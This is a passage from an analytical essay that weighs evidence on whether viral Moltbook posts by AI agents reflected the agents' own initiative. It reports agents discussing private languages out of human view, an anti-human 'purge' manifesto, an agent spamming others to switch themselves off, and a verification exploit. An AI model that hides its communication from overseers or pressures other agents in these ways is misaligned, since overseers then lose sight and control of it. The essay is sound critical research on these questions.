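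None of the studies discussed here replayed a viral post. Li traced the viral subjects by posting times and keywords. Replaying one of those posts would require the owner's cooperation, a log that OpenClaw had not automatically deleted, and access to the model that wrote the post.

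## Why the best-known claims of agent initiative were hard to check

Most people first saw Moltbook's famous posts as screenshots on X, without a log or a replay and often without a link. The people who shared them tended to credit the agents for them. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes several examples. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that people's agents were "self-organizing" and discussing "even how to speak privately". A commentator called Roko thought the forum was "basically proof that AIs can have independent agency". The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that for many questions it doesn't matter whether AIs really have goals, because they act as if they do.

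Tabarrok has a point if the question is what agents might do next, but it doesn't help with who prompted a post.

### Tracing each subject to its first author

Li tried to trace the origins of six of the famous subjects. For each one, Li searched posts and comments for keywords, took the earliest match, and used the coefficient of variation (CoV) to check whether its author posted at regular intervals.

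| Subject | Earliest match (UTC) | Timing of its author | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | People |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | People |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | People |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed | People |
| "My human" | Not given | Unclassified | Moltbook's own text |
| Secret languages | Not given | Unclassified | Mixed |

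Li concludes that no viral subject began with a clearly autonomous agent, but the classification rules had no category for subjects started by an agent. Li attributed a subject to people if its first author posted at irregular intervals (a CoV above 1.0) or if its share of the forum more than halved after the shutdown. Li attributed it to the platform if it matched a suggestion in skill.md, and called it mixed if the evidence was ambiguous. An author who posted exactly every four hours about a subject that stayed popular would have fitted none of these categories.

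Li could also classify only four of the six first authors by their timing. Of all the accounts Li classified, 15.3% counted as autonomous, so the chance that four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one is

$$(1-0.153)^4 \approx 0.51$$

By this calculation, which isn't in Li's paper, Li's finding would turn up about half the time even if an account's timing had nothing to do with whether it started a famous subject. Three or more of the four would be irregular about 39% of the time. The real odds were probably higher, because these accounts were posting before the shutdown, and the gap it left in their posts can make even a perfectly regular account look irregular.

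An owner might have prompted an agent's first post and left later ones to its schedule, or the reverse. A single label for the whole account wouldn't show which posts the owner had prompted.

A keyword search finds the first mention of a subject, which may not be the source of the later posts. Li's keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Many of the agents that later wrote about consciousness probably never read that post. They could have reached the subject on their own, because models drift towards it. Astral Codex Ten mentions Anthropic's report that two Claude models, asked to talk about whatever they want, end up discussing "cosmic bliss".

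An idea is easier to trace when it comes with a rare word. Lewis followed "isnad", the Islamic term for the chain of people who handed down a saying. AI-Noon, the prayer-time agent, explained the idea on the morning of 29 January, and eudaemon_0 made it popular. In the archive, 4,618 posts and comments by other agents contain the word. Of these, 69% name neither agent, 1,431 name eudaemon_0 and 34 name AI-Noon. So even when researchers know which agent introduced an idea, the agents that use it later rarely name that agent.

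### Dominus and the posts about consciousness

At 20:34 UTC on 28 January, the agent Dominus published the seventh post on Moltbook. In it, Dominus wondered whether it was experiencing something when it ran its "learning loop" or just executing instructions, and mentioned "12 hours of autonomous learning" that day. Lewis considers this the first post on the site in which an agent correctly described its own architecture.

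Lewis concedes that the timing of this post does not prove automation, and relies on Dominus's comments instead. That night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after the previous one. Two days later, Dominus posted two twelve-character comments less than a thousandth of a second apart. Software must have sent these comments, and a model very likely wrote the longer ones.

The post that Li identified as the first on consciousness went up 69 minutes before this one, and Dominus probably wrote it too. Li doesn't name its author, but the description fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a Dominus post that Lewis cites. If they are the same post, Li and Lewis drew opposite conclusions about one account. Li thought the text was too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and consistent with careful human composition. This is a poor argument, because the models that run these agents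 have trained on large amounts of text about all three fields and could easily write a short essay connecting them. Lewis's evidence is better, but it bears on who wrote and sent the comments. Dominus's owner could have asked for the posts even if a model wrote them.

The owner was probably involved in some way, because the forum had only just opened and an agent would need some way to hear of it. According to The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, people who create OpenClaw agents then direct them to join. Dominus's owner may have told it to sign up and look around, in which case its first posts were owner-requested. Or the agent may have come across the site during its 12 hours of learning and joined unasked, which would be a plausible case of initiative.

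The next day, Dominus wrote that its owner gave it "AUTONOMY" and would answer a request for direction with "figure it out" or "you decide". If the agent had asked on the evening of the 28th whether it should post and received one of these answers, a chat message would have started the run, even though the owner would remember leaving everything to the agent and the agent would describe itself as free. Only the session log could show whether this happened.

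### A religion founded "while I slept"

The First Prophet of the religion Crustafarianism was an agent named Memeothy. Its owner, who goes by rk, vouched for its initiative, saying that it had started the religion's board "while I slept" and calling the movement "self organizing".

On 30 January, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if rk was telling the truth, individual AIs really had started such boards. On 2 February he said he doubted rk's account, because Claude Opus 4.5 could complete without help only tasks that take a person about four hours. That was long enough to invent a religion and write its manifesto, but Crustafarianism had kept going for three days, while most projects on the forum had died. He guessed that a person was guiding it, that a fixed prompt told the agent to keep working on it, or that some unusual software kept reminding the model of the subject.

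The suspicion is reasonable, but the four-hour figure comes from programming tasks, and he notes that people dispute how well it applies to other tasks. Running a religion on a forum is mostly a series of short jobs, such as admitting a prophet or adding a verse. An agent that wrote "I am the First Prophet" in MEMORY.md would reread the line in each run and could carry on for days without the owner's help. The religion's survival is therefore weak evidence that a person was behind it.

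It should be possible to check part of rk's claim, that rk was asleep at the time. Li's earliest match announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain", which fits a founder who had just taken the first of 64. It appeared at 20:40 UTC, which was 15:40 in New York and 12:40 in San Francisco, but 04:40 the next morning in Singapore. Whether rk was likely to be asleep depends on where rk lives, which neither Li nor Astral Codex Ten reports. The board may also have opened before that post, and the site didn't show which agent had started a board.

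Even if rk was asleep, they could have instructed the agent at bedtime or in a file. Astral Codex Ten's author searched X for owners who had disclosed their prompts and found only four examples, including an agent that talked about its prompt instead of following it. Most of the prompts were variants of "be crazy" or "go viral". An agent told to go viral on Moltbook could well found a religion overnight and surprise its owner, but the post would still follow from the owner's instruction.

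Li also argues that the founding post's absurd tone and precise numbers suggest a human wrote it. But religious writing came easily to these models. Astral Codex Ten discusses earlier chatbots that produced mystical faiths full of spirals and awakenings, usually in long conversations with a person. It describes Crustafarianism as more playful and somewhat more "fake" than those faiths, so style supports Li's view slightly but doesn't settle the question.

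### Private languages and three viral screenshots

On 31 January, Harlan Stewart wrote on X that he had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) reproduces his post.

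| Screenshot | What Stewart found |
|---|---|
| An agent promotes an app called Claude Connection | The same person made the app and the agent |
| ClawdJayesh writes about agents creating their own language | Its owner markets a messaging app for AIs |
| A third post about private communication | The post doesn't exist |

The first agent was almost certainly eudaemon_0, whose owner made the messaging app it campaigned for. Stewart expects agents to become capable of serious scheming eventually, but he criticized Moltbook as a poor experiment for studying it.

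His check is good evidence that the screenshots were not signs of a spontaneous movement, but it does not show how the two real posts came about. An owner who sells a messaging app has a motive to request such posts. The owner also has files about the app on the agent's machine, and a model that reads them at every heartbeat could complain about the lack of private channels without being asked. That would be a scheduled post whose subject came from the owner's work.

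The finding about the third screenshot is also less definite than it sounds. Stewart presumably couldn't find the post, which could mean that somebody fabricated the image or that the author deleted the original. Archives of the forum might help, but they have gaps. When Lewis compared the agent void_watcher's profile with the public archive in July, the archive lacked two posts and eight comments that were on the live site.

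On 31 January an agent called void_watcher published Moltspeak, a language it said it had developed with a team of six agents, including a poet, a type theorist and a skeptic whose job was to kill the project. The language had four words for "I", one of them for an agent that has reconstructed itself from a summary. It also had different forms of "know" for things learned in training and things reasoned out. Lewis found no later version, and void_watcher stopped posting on 2 February.

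Moltspeak was hardly secret, because void_watcher published its design on a public site. There is also no app for sale in Lewis's account. But Lewis's evidence of automation concerns void_watcher's quick replies to comments, and the only source for the team of six is the agent's own post. An owner could have typed "invent a language for AIs" before the agent started.

Li's keywords for secret-language claims included "AI-to-AI" and "code between", so an advertisement for a messaging app would count as one, just as Moltspeak would.

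Dhruv Batra, who worked on a 2017 Facebook chatbot study that also set off talk of a secret language, told Fortune (2026) that he was watching the "same movie play out". He said people want to see intentions in things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". His experience gives weight to his view of the public's reaction, but it doesn't establish which explanation applies to which post. An owner's order and a heartbeat run are both mechanistic, so his remark doesn't distinguish between them.

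### The "Total Purge" manifesto

Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* described the agents as communicating "without human intervention". One of its examples was a post titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called humans failures made of "rot and greed". The newspaper said the agent appeared to have been deleted from the platform.

There is less evidence about this claim than about any of the others. The article doesn't name the agent or say when it posted, and nobody could ask the owner without knowing which account it was. If the account is gone, so is the X handle on its profile, which is the usual way to reach the owner. Either an embarrassed owner or a moderator could have been responsible for the deletion.

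Li's earliest match for hostility to humans may be a different post. The gaps between its author's posts had a coefficient of variation of 0.881. An agent that visited on a perfectly regular schedule but posted on only 22% of its visits would have the same value without any prompting.

An owner can easily order a manifesto like "Total Purge". The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* shows a post by an X user, KookCapitalLLC, who had directed a bot to publish its plan to "overthrow humanity". An owner could have produced "Total Purge" the same way in a minute, but this isn't evidence that one did, because a model trained on a lot of science fiction can also write such a text when told only to post something. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made this point to the Associated Press, whose report The Independent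 carried. He expected an agent with that instruction to write something like a Reddit comment with AI clichés.

The manifesto was also unusual for the forum. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of posts and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. People who encountered Moltbook through screenshots saw a selection in which these rare posts were very prominent.

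### "The humans are screenshotting us"

In a long post, eudaemon_0 complained that people were sharing the agents' conversations on social media as evidence of an AI conspiracy. Hindustan Times listed the post among the agents' reactions to being watched. Many readers found it striking that an agent had noticed the sharing.

The complaint was accurate, since people were doing exactly that. Astral Codex Ten proposes this kind of accuracy as one test of whether Moltbook is "real". If an agent complains that its owner is making it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site, the test is whether the site exists and the work is going badly. This is useful for catching inventions. In one example, an agent thanked another for a new workflow and said that it used to debate software architecture for weeks. Astral Codex Ten points out that these agents had existed for only a few weeks and couldn't have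 done this.

A true statement can still come from the owner. In another case, described on Astral Codex Ten, an agent called Emma told a story from the previous year, before OpenClaw was in general use, and other agents doubted it. Emma pointed to a comment that its owner had left on Reddit. The blog's author found the comment, which was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma, but he still wondered whether the agent had somehow kept the memory or the owner had suggested the post.

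eudaemon_0 could have learned about the screenshots from at least three sources: its owner, a search of the web or X, or other agents' posts. Other agents' posts are a plausible source because eudaemon_0 followed the forum closely. When an agent called SHAKEAI falsely announced on 4 February that eudaemon_0 had joined its protocol, eudaemon_0 published a denial six minutes later. The owner is also a plausible source because he was promoting private messaging for agents, and a post about humans watching agents makes a good case for it.

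The log of that run would contain whatever the model had read about the screenshots. If it included an article or another agent's post but no message from the owner, the agent probably found the subject itself. The post would most likely still count as scheduled, because eudaemon_0 was a heavy user of the forum.

### Claims that people wrote the posts

Sceptics often had no better evidence than the enthusiasts. The Daily Dot quotes a software engineer, 0xCygaar, who guaranteed that most of the top posts were "just humans pretending to be AI", a claim the article rightly calls unverifiable. KookCapitalLLC concluded from the "overthrow humanity" demonstration that the forum was "just humans posting through the backend". But in that demonstration a bot was following an order, so the post was made by an agent at its owner's request, and that doesn't require a person to use the key.

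Press reports of Li's paper drew a similar unsupported conclusion. ETV Bharat wrote that the paper had found "humans were writing in character" on many high-profile accounts. Li measured how regularly accounts posted, and an owner who types "post something" at odd hours leaves the same irregular gaps as an owner who writes the text.

On 10 February, Peter Girnus introduced himself in an X post as Agent #847,291 on Moltbook, then wrote "I am not an agent." He said he was a product manager in Atlanta who had joined on 28 January and pretended to be a bot. ETV Bharat reported this without questioning it. It also reported his claim that he had written a viral manifesto on "digital autonomy" that Karpathy had praised.

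The post is probably satire. An account that joined on 28 January can't have been the 847,291st, because by Li's count the site had only about 150,000 agents after three days. ETV Bharat links Girnus to the TrendAI Zero Day Initiative, a security research programme, which fits poorly with the job he describes. The salary and the dog's name read like a joke about the technology industry. These details aren't conclusive, since a real impostor could make up a number or a job, and ETV Bharat doesn't report having asked him.

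Girnus's claim to have written the manifesto would be weak evidence even if he was serious. ETV Bharat gives no account name or link to the manifesto, so readers couldn't check whether the post existed. He could have proved that he controlled the account by publishing a code from it, as Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's owner to do. To show that he wrote the text himself, he would also have needed something like a dated draft.

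### Papers that treated every post as an agent's own

Some researchers didn't examine who prompted the posts in their leading claims. In the abstract of *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues write that agents "spontaneously develop" governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. "Spontaneously" is a claim about causes, which a count of posts and comments can't support. In the same abstract, they are more sceptical about whether the agents' interaction amounts to social life.

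*Humans welcome to observe* (2026) analyzes 44,411 posts from before 1 February, with the stated aim of understanding "the behavior of AI agents". Two accounts made 7,179 posts on 31 January, and 10a Labs suspects that a single operator ran both. If the dataset includes all of these posts, they make up 16% of it, and its averages could partly reflect one person's campaign.

De Marzo and colleagues still describe the forum as "exclusively populated by AI agents" in the version of their abstract dated 7 October 2026, eight months after reporters had shown that people could post with an agent's key. The assumption matters less for their main results about how activity and popularity are distributed, since the finding that a few posts get most of the attention holds whoever wrote them. It matters more when they compare the "collective behavior" of AI agents with that of people, because people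 may have produced some of the behaviour attributed to agents.

A more careful wording would be "posts by accounts registered to agents". It is clumsy, but it doesn't imply a cause that the researchers haven't tested.

### Obstacles common to the five claims

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how manipulation spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, it concluded that attribution between human and AI authors was "fundamentally ambiguous", and that people could influence posts through several channels the forum couldn't close. Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, but the institute's conclusion has held up better on the public evidence than Li's tracing. "Fundamentally" is too strong only because the owners' private logs could settle many cases, but none of the five claims came with such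 a log.

When a post had been deleted or was shared as an image without a link, outsiders couldn't find its time, its author or the rest of the thread. Platformer lists further popular screenshots that turned out to be fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. People therefore had good reason to doubt even genuine posts, and that doubt was hard to remove once the original was gone.

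Verifying an account also did not settle who was behind its posts. An account called Grok published a tender post about Elon Musk, and the real Grok's X account had confirmed that the forum account was its own. Astral Codex Ten reports that a person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit". The blogger guessed that asking the real Grok on X to repeat the verification message might have been enough.

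Money gave people reasons to overstate or understate agents' initiative. Li mentions a memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency, that rose 1,800% on the idea that machines were becoming sentient. The agent Shellraiser, which declared itself king, had a coin with a nominal value of $4.35 million, although Astral Codex Ten's author assumed the figure was fake. People could also gain attention. The owner of the samaltman account, which spammed other agents with attempts to make them switch off, said his agent had gone rogue after he told it to save the environment. The blog's author didn't believe him, called it performance art, and thought no other agent of this kind had shown so much independence.

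Finally, people used "autonomous" for several different things.

| What "autonomous" meant | Example | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The account posts at regular intervals | Li's label for accounts with a low CoV | Post times |
| Software runs for hours without supervision | Dominus's "12 hours of autonomous learning" | Session log, activity record |
| The agent may decide some things without asking | Dominus on its owner's "you decide" | Owner's messages and files |
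| No person had any part in the post | Hindustan Times' "without human intervention" | Files, messages and log, and perhaps a replay |

Sara, another early agent, used the word in the third sense. It sorted its actions into those that were safe to do alone, those that needed care and those it always had to refer to its owner. "Delegated agency", which Li uses once, would be clearer here because it implies that somebody delegated it.

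Suppose an owner writes "start a movement on Moltbook and don't ask me about details" in a file and goes to bed, and the agent founds a religion at 4 a.m. during an ordinary heartbeat run. The owner can truthfully call the agent autonomous in the second and third senses, and Li's method might classify it as autonomous in the first. A newspaper that repeated the word in the fourth sense would be wrong, even though everyone it quoted had told the truth.
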